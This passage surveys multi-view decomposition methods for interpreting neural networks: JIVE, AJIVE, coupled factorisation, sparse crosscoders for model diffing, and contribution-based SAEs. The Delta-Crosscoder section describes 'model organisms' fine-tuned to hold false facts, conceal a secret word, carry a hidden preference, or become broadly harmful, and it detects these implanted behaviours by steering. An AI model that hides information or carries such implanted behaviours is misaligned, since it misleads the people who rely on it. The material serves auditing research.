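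Feng and colleagues constructed such a case by simulating 100 samples with 100 variables in X and 10,000 in Y. The tables shared one component, X had one individual component and Y had two. The closest individual components were 45° apart. The permutation test found two joint components, and JIVE put X's individual component in the joint part. JIVE gave the correct answer when they supplied the correct numbers of components. A permutation test detects whether patterns in two tables are related, but components can be related without being the same.

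### AJIVE for two views

Angle-based JIVE (AJIVE) replaces the alternating steps with three calculations, each done once. The first is a separate SVD of each table, from which the analyst keeps only the score vectors of the largest few components, U₁ and U₂. Because these vectors have length one, the tables don't need to be scaled to equal size.

The second calculation places the two sets of score vectors side by side in a matrix M = [U₁ U₂] and computes its SVD. Suppose there is only one score vector from each view, p and q, with an angle θ between them. Then

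MᵀM = [[1, cos θ], [cos θ, 1]]

and the squared singular values of M are this matrix's eigenvalues, 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ. The larger one belongs to the direction of p + q, halfway between the two vectors, and AJIVE uses this direction as the joint score. With more than one score vector in each view, each principal angle gives its own pair of values in the same way.

Take two components from each view, with principal angles of 14° and 60°.

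| Principal angle | Correlation | 1 + cos θ | 1 − cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14° | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

A value of 2 means a perfect match, and 1 means no relationship. AJIVE sets a cut-off between them based on how far noise could separate two estimates of the same component.

Noise tilts each view's estimated scores away from the true ones. A 1972 theorem by Per-Åke Wedin shows that the sine of the tilt angle is at most the strength of the noise along the estimated components divided by the smallest singular value the analyst kept. If this ratio is 0.17 in both views, neither tilt exceeds 10°, because sin 10° ≈ 0.17. Two estimates of one shared component can then be at most 20° apart, which gives a squared singular value of at least 1 + cos 20° ≈ 1.94. So in the example, the components at 14° count as shared and those at 60° as correlated individual components.

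Feng and colleagues cannot observe the noise directly, so they estimate its strength by drawing random directions perpendicular to the components they kept and measuring the data along them. They do this 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the resulting angles as the cut-off.

The method also requires the angle to be smaller than chance would produce. It repeatedly replaces U₁ and U₂ with random subspaces of the same dimensions, records the smallest angle each time, and takes the 5th percentile of these angles as the cutoff. On the scale of squared singular values, the equivalent is the 95th percentile of the largest value. The paper's text gives the 5th percentile here, but a figure caption correctly gives the 95th. This second requirement is weak for tables with many rows. With 50 components per view and 10,000 rows, the smallest angle between random subspaces is about 82°, so even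 components 60° apart pass easily.

In an earlier version of the simulation, reported in *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (Feng, Hannig and Marron, 2015), the principal angles were 10.99° and 47.11°, with squared singular values of 1.98 and 1.68. Only the first angle was below the cut-off of 31.29° (a squared singular value of 1.85), so the method correctly found one joint component.

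The third calculation projects each original table onto the joint scores to obtain its joint part. AJIVE removes any joint component that has too little variation in one of the tables to pass the threshold from the first step. An SVD of what is left in each table, cut off at the same threshold, then gives the individual components, and the remainder is noise. The analyst regresses each table's joint part on the joint scores to get the joint components' loadings in that table.

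Feng and colleagues prove that the joint and individual parts are unique if the tables contain no noise. This uniqueness applies to each part as a whole, so a single joint component may still be a mixture.

### Choosing how many components to keep

The result depends heavily on how many components the analyst keeps from each table in the first step. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the method found no joint components when two were kept from each table, because about 80% of the shared component was in the third principal component of Y. Keeping two from X and three from Y gave the correct answer. Keeping three from each loosened the noise limit so much that the individual components at 45° also counted as shared. Feng and colleagues recommend trying several numbers, chosen where the singular values drop sharply, and warn that automatic methods usually keep too many components.

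The noise limit can also be too high when a table is far from square, which may lead AJIVE to find spurious joint components. In simulations, the limit for the 10,000-by-100 table exceeded the true angle every time, even at settings where it should have done so only half the time. A table with 100,000 text positions and 768 neurons is also far from square, so an analyst should confirm its joint components on held-out documents.

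With more than two views, AJIVE counts a component as joint only if it appears in all of them. Feng and colleagues analysed four kinds of genetic and protein measurements from 616 breast tumours. A second joint component passed the angle test but had too little variation in the mutation table, so AJIVE removed it. They found it again by running AJIVE on the individual parts of the other three tables, and its scores separated one tumour subtype from the rest almost perfectly. In a network, a component present in layers 5 to 7 but absent from layer 8 would end up in the individual parts of layers 5, 6 and 7. The analyst would have to run AJIVE again on those layers to find that they share it.

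### JIVE on word embeddings

Wang and Li (2020) applied JIVE to pairs of word embeddings in *Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings*. Each row was a word and each column was an embedding dimension. They used the original alternating algorithm, but chose the number of joint components with the Wedin limit because a permutation test would have taken too long on so many words.

One comparison paired a 50-dimensional FastText embedding with a 100-dimensional one. The joint part had 50 dimensions, and its scores accounted for 84.6% of the variation in the larger embedding. With a vocabulary of 18,193 words, 50 unrelated score vectors would account for about 0.3%. The smaller embedding therefore contains most of what the larger one does. The joint scores also accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the smaller embedding, which is weak evidence of shared structure by itself because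 50 joint scores can always reproduce a table with 50 columns.

They also compared two algorithms, GloVe and word2vec, both trained on Twitter posts. The joint part had 172 dimensions and accounted for 95.3% of the variation in GloVe and 72.1% in word2vec. When they compared word2vec trained on Twitter with word2vec trained on Google News, the joint part accounted for 72.5% of the variation in the Twitter version and 82.1% in the Google News version. Both the algorithm and the training text seem to matter, although the two members of every pair had a lot in common.

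Wang and Li tested whether the parts contained useful information by using them as input to a small neural network that classified tweets as positive or negative.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original GloVe embedding | 86.9% |
| Original word2vec embedding | 90.4% |
| Joint part only | 88.5% |
| Joint part and both individual parts | 96.2% |

The joint part does better than GloVe with fewer dimensions, which suggests that the shared variation matters for this task. The last row is harder to interpret because it combines information from two embeddings, and Wang and Li did not test simply placing the two original embeddings side by side. They found that splitting word2vec into its joint and individual parts and putting them back together raised its accuracy to 95.9%. The joint part may bring in some information from GloVe, but the change in the scale of the columns may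 also help, as it probably did for Lewis and colleagues. On film reviews, no combination of parts from the Twitter and Google News embeddings did better than the original Google News embedding.

The classifier tests each part as a whole and does not show what any single component means. JIVE also misses nonlinear relationships between views. *DeepJIVE*, a 2025 variant, replaces JIVE's linear maps with neural networks to look for these relationships.

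### Coupled matrix factorisation

Coupled matrix factorisation approximates every view with the same scores, X₁ ≈ ZB₁, X₂ ≈ ZB₂ and so on, and minimises the sum of the squared errors. It doesn't separate joint from individual components in advance, so the analyst has to tell them apart by their loadings. Because the method sums errors across views, the scale of each view affects the result.

Researchers usually require all scores and loadings to be zero or positive, so that components can add to each other but never cancel. This excludes a mixture such as "cat − car", which has a negative loading. More than one answer may still remain, because if all the scores and loadings are well above zero, the analyst can mix the components slightly without making anything negative. The requirement suits images and the outputs of ReLU layers, which are never negative. For other layers, a variant allows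 some of the factors to be negative.

The usual algorithm starts with random positive values for Z and each B. It then updates them in turn, multiplying every entry by a nonnegative ratio so that none becomes negative. Different starting values can lead to different solutions.

*A Peek Into the Hidden Layers of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Saini and Papalexakis, 2018) applies this method to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The views are the pixels of the test images and the activations of the network's two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image. Each component therefore has a score for every image, a picture made of pixel loadings, and a set of neurons in each layer.

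Saini and Papalexakis trained the network on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, and its accuracy was 83%, 89%, 93% and 95% respectively. With 10 to 50 components, the factorisation had a lower error for the networks trained on less data. The error was also lower for networks trained on only some of the digits. They conclude that poorly trained networks have simpler activations, which fewer components can describe. In a second paper, *Characterizing & Exploring Deep CNN Representations Using Factorization* (2018), they report that the factorisation error follows the test loss during training. They suggest using this error to decide when to stop training without labelled test data.

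The error may be lower simply because a network with less training has smaller activations. Saini and Papalexakis do not describe any scaling of the activations, and halving them all would halve the reconstruction error without changing their structure. Dividing the error by the size of the activations would distinguish this explanation from the claim that the structure is simpler. The paper's plots of singular values give that claim some support, but the same check would be useful there.

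Their 2022 follow-up, *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, focuses on what the components mean. It applies the method, with 20 components, to three layers of ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, using 3,000 images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The analysis took less than 15 minutes. Many components matched recognisable groups of classes, although the factorisation did not use class labels. One component had its highest scores on willows, maples, pines and oaks, and another on sharks, dolphins and whales. In deeper layers, different components relied on increasingly separate sets of neurons.

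The pixel loadings suggest what a component responds to. For a component that combined mountains, castles and bridges, the loadings were blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. They are averages over many images, so they work best when the images have a similar layout. In some comparisons with other methods for highlighting important pixels, the loadings emphasised the background instead of the object.

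Saini and Papalexakis also varied the penalty on the scores by a factor of 1,000. The pattern of similarities between images hardly changed, with agreement of 0.95 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the result doesn't depend much on the penalty, but this test didn't check whether it depends on the random starting values.

In a final experiment, Saini and Papalexakis took a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and analysed its activations on CIFAR-100. One component grouped dolphins, whales and open plains, none of which the network had learned to classify. They then used TCAV, which measures whether a small change in the activations towards a concept would raise the network's score for a class. The scores for ships, aeroplanes and birds responded most to this component. They suggest that all of these images tend to have a blue background. The link to class scores comes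 from TCAV, because the factorisation includes the inputs and hidden layers but not the outputs.

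## Finding sparse components shared across layers and models

CCA and AJIVE, like PCA, cannot separate features that a network stores in superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, but it covers only one view. A *crosscoder* is an SAE with a single set of features that reconstructs several views at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic. They applied it to several layers of one model and to the same layer of several models. Researchers call the second use *model diffing*, after the tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file.

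### From activations to one sparse code and back

Suppose the two views are activations from the same layer of a base model and a chat model. The chat model is the result of *fine-tuning*, here some further training of the base model on conversations. For each position in a text, the crosscoder multiplies each model's activation vector by a separate encoder matrix, adds the results and applies a ReLU:

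f = ReLU(W_base h_base + W_chat h_chat + b)

The vector f has one score per feature, and both models share it. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared scores:

ĥ_base = D_base f + c_base
ĥ_chat = D_chat f + c_chat

Column i of each decoder is the direction of feature i in that model. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity term:

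‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖)

A third layer or model adds another encoder, another decoder and another term to each sum.

For example, a crosscoder might have a single feature and read two neurons from each model. At some position, the chat model's activations are (1.8, 0) and the base model's are (0, 0.6). If the feature's encoder weights are (1, 0) for the chat model and (0, ⅓) for the base model, its score is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. If its decoder directions are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.3), multiplying them by 2 reproduces both activation vectors exactly. The sparsity term is λ × 2 × (0.9 + 0.3) = 2.4λ.

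The two decoder directions in this example are perpendicular, and the loss does not discourage this. Lindsey and colleagues point out that in a crosscoder, a feature is the same in two views if it is active on the same inputs. An earlier method that fitted one dictionary to all layers instead required a feature to have the same direction in every layer.

The sparsity term adds the two decoder norms. One could instead join the two directions into a single long vector and use its length. Suppose a feature has a norm of 0.9 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Raising the base model norm to 0.3 adds 0.3 to the sum, but only about 0.05 to the length, which becomes √(0.9² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.95. The sum therefore pushes weak directions towards zero much harder. Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum when the aim is to find features that belong to one view, or to compare the loss with that of separate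 SAEs.

### Relative decoder norms

Analysts compare a feature's decoder norms to decide whether it is shared or specific to one model. The *relative decoder norm* is the norm in one model divided by the sum of both. For the feature above, it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75 for the chat model and 0.25 for the base model. A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both reconstructions, and a value near 0 or 1 means it contributes to only one.

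Some papers use a different formula for the same purpose. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

| Norms in the chat and base models | Norm divided by the sum | Rescaled difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
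| 0.9 and 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 and 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, the feature in the second row counts as shared under one formula and specific under the other. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if its rescaled difference is at least 0.9, so its base norm can be up to a fifth of its chat norm. The scale of the activations also matters, as the chat activations in their models were larger overall, which moved the whole distribution towards the chat side.

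Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. The relative norms clearly separated the features into three groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Most of the specific features had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the agreement was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts behind these features in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

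### How the L1 penalty makes shared features look specific

Minder and colleagues found two ways that the sparsity term, an L1 penalty, can by itself produce much of the pattern in the three groups. The groups may therefore not show which features fine-tuning added.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature adds 1 unit to the chat activations whenever it is present and 0.25 units to the base activations. For a contribution of true size s, training pushes the crosscoder towards the reconstructed size p that minimises (s − p)² + λp. The minimum is at p = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.6, the chat contribution shrinks from 1 to 0.7, and the base contribution shrinks from 0.25 to 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1 for the chat model, although the feature is also present in the base model at a quarter of the strength. The missing 0.25 units become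 part of the base model's reconstruction error.

The second is *latent decoupling*. The crosscoder can represent a concept present in both models with one shared feature, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs. If the directions and scores are the same, the penalty is f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_chat‖ either way, so using the shared feature doesn't lower the loss. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

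They test for both problems with *latent scaling*. For each chat-only feature, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's reconstruction error. They do the same for the chat model's error, computed without the feature, and divide the first multiple by the second. In the example above the ratio is 0.25, which recovers the strength that the penalty removed. A second ratio, fitted to the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects concepts that other features reconstruct in the base model. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

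They trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with an average of 100 active features per position. Most of its 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. The same problems appeared in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained and in models from the Llama 3 family. A list of "new" features from an L1 crosscoder is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning unless the analyst applies such a test.

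### BatchTopK and designated shared features

*BatchTopK* replaces the penalty with a fixed budget. For a batch of 1,000 positions and a budget of 100 features per position, it multiplies each score by the feature's summed decoder norms, keeps the 100,000 largest results, and sets the others to zero. A single position can have more or fewer than 100 active features. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize a small decoder norm, so weak directions remain. Splitting a shared concept into two features uses two places in the budget instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

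On the same Gemma models, most chat-only features of a BatchTopK crosscoder passed the latent scaling test. Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affect the output by adding the contributions of chosen features to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Near the start of a response, adding all features reduced the divergence by 78% with either crosscoder. For BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and added half of them at a time. The more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the lower relative norms reduced the divergence more than the other half, so its relative norms did not indicate which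 features matter.

Many of the BatchTopK features have recognisable meanings. There are features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, requests for dangerous instructions, and remarks that stereotype a group. About 40% of the features are active mostly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone brought the base model's predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most specific half of the features did. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful for this than the part it did reconstruct.

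Another problem is that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. One remedy is to designate some features in advance as shared. These have the same decoder direction in both models and a lower sparsity penalty, so they can capture the variation the models have in common and leave the other features to describe the differences.

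In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder that combined designated shared features with BatchTopK. They compared an ordinary "dense" language model with a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks. They trained the two five-layer models separately on a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the third layer's activations. Of its features, 910 were specific to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 18,940 were shared.

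The relative norms did not form three separate groups here, so these counts depend on the cut-offs Chaudhari and colleagues chose, 0.3 and 0.7. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. However, its specific features were active on more inputs than the shared ones, though one would expect specialised features to be active on fewer. These specific features may be the dense, mixed features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe, but nobody has yet examined what they mean.

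Chaudhari and colleagues also found that many supposedly shared features had decoder directions with a cosine near zero, and took this as a sign that the standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But a low cosine is weak evidence for this, because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. The cosines near 1 among the designated shared features are not evidence about the models either, because those features have the same direction by construction. Some other features had cosines near −1, which unrelated coordinates would almost never produce, and the paper does not explain them. Designating shared features makes more sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, which usually share most of their coordinates.

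### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK is also biased, because it fills its budget with features that have large scores and large summed norms, and those are usually common features that both models share. Suppose activations have a typical length of 10, and fine-tuning adds a direction of length 0.1 at one position in a hundred. Capturing that change perfectly reduces the average squared error by 0.0001, out of a total of about 100, so training barely pushes a crosscoder to learn it, even if it changes the model's behaviour noticeably.

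In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations, Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_base. In the example above, Δ consists entirely of the small change. They designate 20% of the features as shared and exclude these from predicting Δ, so the remaining features have to describe it. They also add training texts with responses written by one of the two models, because those texts are more likely to contain the behaviour that fine-tuning changed.

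Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten *model organisms*, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two had learned false facts, one had been trained not to reveal a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice. For each model, they took the three specific features with the highest relative norms and *steered* the model by adding or subtracting a feature's decoder direction while it generated text. A method succeeded if at least one feature changed the behaviour as expected and was most active on relevant text.

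| Method | Organisms identified, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, budget of 200 | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, budget of 400 | 4 |

For the cat preference, steering had only weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated questions. Kassem and colleagues call it a "false positive" when a method fails to identify an organism, but this is a false negative, so the table doesn't show how often a method reports a difference that isn't there. They checked for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the relative norms of the non-shared features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations on the same text, which makes Δ zero. Comparing a model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary text would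 be a harder test.

This task may not require a crosscoder. The Activation Difference Lens works on activation differences without a sparse dictionary and lets an AI agent question the model. It did about as well as the crosscoder on three of the four kinds of organism and better on the fourth, the cat preference.

The steering results also show that the later layers of the base model could already respond to a direction that the crosscoder treats as specific to the fine-tuned model. One model organism had learned that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The base model normally answers that this claim is false, but it answered that the claim is true once Kassem and colleagues added the feature's direction to its activations. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs, a limit that Minder and colleagues also acknowledge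 in their own work.

### Features across the layers of one model

Many features persist through a language model because each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. Separate SAEs for each layer list such a feature repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues describe an example where three features produce 13 entries in separate SAEs but only three in an ideal crosscoder. They were also motivated by the possibility that several layers build one feature together, so that no single layer contains all of it.

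A crosscoder trained on all layers of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. With large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded before and after it, often gradually, and their directions usually drifted from layer to layer.

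Decoder norms may exaggerate how much crosscoder features depend on several layers. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) compares two measures. *Norm coherence* is the sum of a feature's decoder norms over the layers, divided by the largest of them, so with eight layers it ranges from 1 to 8. *Functional coherence* replaces each layer's norm with the relative change in the feature's score when that layer's activations are set to zero at the crosscoder's input. If removing one layer changes the score by 80% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.7) / 0.8 ≈ 1.9, even if all eight decoder norms are equal and norm coherence is therefore 8.

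A standard crosscoder on eight layers of the language model Pythia-410M had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. The low functional coherence may have another explanation, because it measures only what the encoder reads. The residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next, so an encoder can detect a feature from one or two layers even if the feature is present in all eight.

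To fix this, they replace the separate matrices for each layer with a factorisation in which layers share parameters. Each encoder or decoder weight comes from multiplying three small matrices, one for the neuron, one for the feature and one for the layer. They also hide each layer from the encoder with 5% probability during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct it. They evaluate the features by using them to classify texts by subject, language, sentiment and similar properties. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

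| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised, with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorisation improves classification considerably, but on its own it left functional coherence at about 2 on Pythia-410M. Hiding layers during training doubled functional coherence, as expected, since this training penalises reliance on a single layer, but it lowered the F1 score on every model. Features that depend on more layers were therefore not more useful for these tasks.

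The full method produced 3 to 13 times as many features with a recognisable meaning as standard crosscoders, as judged by a language model. On Gemma2-2B the count rose from 405 to 3,319, out of 16,384 features. Demou and colleagues warn that the judge does not always reliably distinguish meaning from grammar. They trained each version once, so the results do not show how much the numbers vary between runs.

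### One dictionary for separately trained models

A standard crosscoder adds the encoder outputs of all its models, so computing the scores requires every model. Researchers who want one dictionary for many models have tried to remove this requirement. In a *universal SAE*, a 2025 design for vision models, one randomly chosen model encodes each training batch, and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from the resulting scores. SPARC, a design for vision and multimodal models, gives each model its own scores but adds them across models to choose which features are active.

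Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE combines these ideas for four language models with about a billion parameters each. An earlier section described how it aligns tokens and scales scores. Each model has its own encoder, decoder and scores. SharedSAE selects the active features using all four models together half of the time, and using a single random model otherwise. The loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing the other three models' activations from each model's scores. Ognev and colleagues trained the earlier designs on the same text for comparison.

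| Method | Average share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing alone | 0.803 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 |
| SPARC, each model choosing alone | 0.613 |
| Standard crosscoder | 0.574 |

The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder come partly from Gemma's much larger activations. The crosscoder explained 0.23 of the variance for Gemma and 0.68 to 0.69 for the other models.

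When each model chose its own 128 features for a piece of text, all four agreed on 59 of them on average. For a typical feature, the scores from two models had a correlation of about 0.79, which is 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs whose features the researchers matched afterwards. Training directly rewards this agreement, so the models might not have shared these features without that reward. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a model left out of the original training. In four such tests, the new model's reconstruction was on average 98% as good as that of its own SAE. The new encoder still trains on the features that the original models choose, but the tests show that a sparse code learned from three models can describe most of the variation in a fourth.

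Descriptions of the features also transferred. An automatic test rated how clearly each description identified the inputs on which a feature is active, and these ratings had a correlation of over 0.9 between models. But only 10.6% of the descriptions, tested on each model, passed the researchers' threshold for clarity.

### Same scores, different computations

A single crosscoder feature can reconstruct two models well even when the models compute different things. Suppose a neuron in model A responds to wheels and a neuron in model B responds to windscreens, and the training pictures contain only cars and cats. One feature with encoder weights of ½ and ½ and decoder weights of 1 and 1 reconstructs both models perfectly.

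| Picture | Neuron in A | Neuron in B | Shared score | Reconstruction of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| bicycle (not in the data) | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ and ½ |

The relative decoder norm is 0.5, and an analyst would probably label the feature "car". The difference between the neurons shows up only if the data includes the bicycle. Even if both neurons responded to the same thing, B's could have an outgoing weight of zero, so that B never uses it. The crosscoder would be exactly the same, because its loss contains no outgoing weights or outputs. A shared feature shows that some activity in both models varies together on the data used. Finding out how each model computes that activity, and whether the output depends on it, requires examining the weights or intervening.

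The interventions by Ognev and colleagues suggest that the difference matters in practice. They measured how strongly each labelled feature affects each model's output. Between pairs of models, these effects had an average correlation of 0.48, well below the correlation for descriptions. Steering the same feature moved all the models towards the same concept, but features that only detect particular tokens had no effect when steered. Similarly, when Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compare layers in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, they treat interventions and ablations as the main independent evidence, because their measures of correspondence overlap with their training objective.

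The comparison can also include the output. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during pretraining, for three language models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints around jumps in the model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also uses crosscoders on checkpoints.

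They estimated how much ablating each feature at each checkpoint would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. They then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all the checkpoints compared. The resulting share is calculated like the relative decoder norm, but with effects in place of norms. One feature, which detects "man", had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered for agreement early and late in training but hardly at all at the middle checkpoint.

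These shares ignore the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps one checkpoint and harms another by the same amount gets 0.5, the same as one that helps both equally. They also omit the size of the effect, which is why Bayazit and colleagues examined only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The effects are estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablation, and they apply only to verb agreement.

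A joint score also does not show which model makes a feature active. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, a study of a training method in which a small "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model scores every token. Their crosscoder covered the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. The two students' activations differed by only 7–12% of their length. If both activations are roughly the same number h, their encoders contribute w₁h + w₂h to the score, so weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) give the same score. Training therefore fixes the sum of the weights but leaves their difference almost arbitrary. Encoding the first student's activation alone would give 0.5h with the first pair of weights and 3h with the second.

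Their solution, the *swap readout*, puts the same student's activations into both student encoders and keeps the teacher's input unchanged. Only the sum of the two encoders' weights then matters, so any difference in the scores between two students must come from their activations. In three experiments, the activation frequency of over 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's own level.

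Yu and colleagues conclude that the student learned no new features and only changed how it used old ones. But they used BatchTopK crosscoders, which missed at least half of the narrow changes that Kassem and colleagues tested, so they could have missed a small new feature.

The evidence that changes in feature use affect behaviour is stronger because it includes an intervention. Students that first trained on the teacher's written solutions averaged 22.0% accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 17.6% for students that did not. Yu and colleagues applied the feature changes from this training to a student that had skipped it, without altering its weights, and its accuracy came close to that of the student trained on the solutions. Applying the same changes to randomly shuffled features did not have this effect.

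## Finding components through their effect on the output

A crosscoder's loss includes activations but not outputs, so the crosscoder can learn a shared feature that one of the models never uses. Analysts can avoid this problem by recording how much each part of a network affects the output, rather than how active it is, and then decomposing those effects.

### Activations and contributions

Suppose two hidden neurons, A and B, have the same incoming weights, so their activations are identical on every input. A's outgoing weight is 3 and B's is −1. Each neuron's *contribution* to the output is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weight.

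| Input | Activations of A and B | Contributions of A and B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 6, −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

PCA on the activations gives one component with equal loadings on A and B, which suggests that the two neurons have the same function. PCA on the contributions also gives one component, but its loading on A is three times as large as that on B and has the opposite sign, because B partly cancels A. If B's outgoing weight were zero, all its contributions would be zero and B would not appear in the decomposition. Contributions also don't depend on the arbitrary scale of the activations, so they are the same in the one-number networks with weights (2, 3) and (6, 1).

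In a network this small, the analyst could find a neuron's effect on the output by looking at its outgoing weights. In a deep network, a neuron's effect depends on which later neurons are on, so the same neuron can raise the output on one image and lower it on another. The analyst therefore has to estimate contributions separately for each input.

### CODEC

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, which fits a sparse autoencoder to contributions instead of activations.

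The simplest estimate of a neuron's contribution multiplies its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals the activation h up to a maximum of 1, and h = 3. The gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, even though removing the neuron would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Integrated Gradients* raises the activation gradually from a baseline, usually zero, and multiplies the total change in activation by the average gradient along the way. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the contribution is 3 × ⅓ = 1. Another version changes the input image gradually and tracks each neuron's response. The contributions of all the neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output.

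The output must be a single number, because separate contributions to all 1,000 class scores would fill a three-dimensional array. Melander and colleagues chose the top logit, the score of the class that the network predicts. They computed contributions to it with ten steps of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In each layer, they summed the contributions of each channel (the output of one filter) over all positions in the image. They then fitted an SAE with three times as many components as channels to the positive contributions. It explained about 85% of the variance on average, compared with 84% for SAEs on activations.

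Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer, and they became sparser with depth. In early layers, a channel that strongly supported the prediction at some positions usually opposed it strongly at others. This correlation between support and opposition weakened in later layers, where channels tended to have effects of one sign. Contributions also varied in more directions. When Melander and colleagues averaged contributions and activations over the images in a class, it took more principal components to explain 95% of the variance in the contributions than in the activations.

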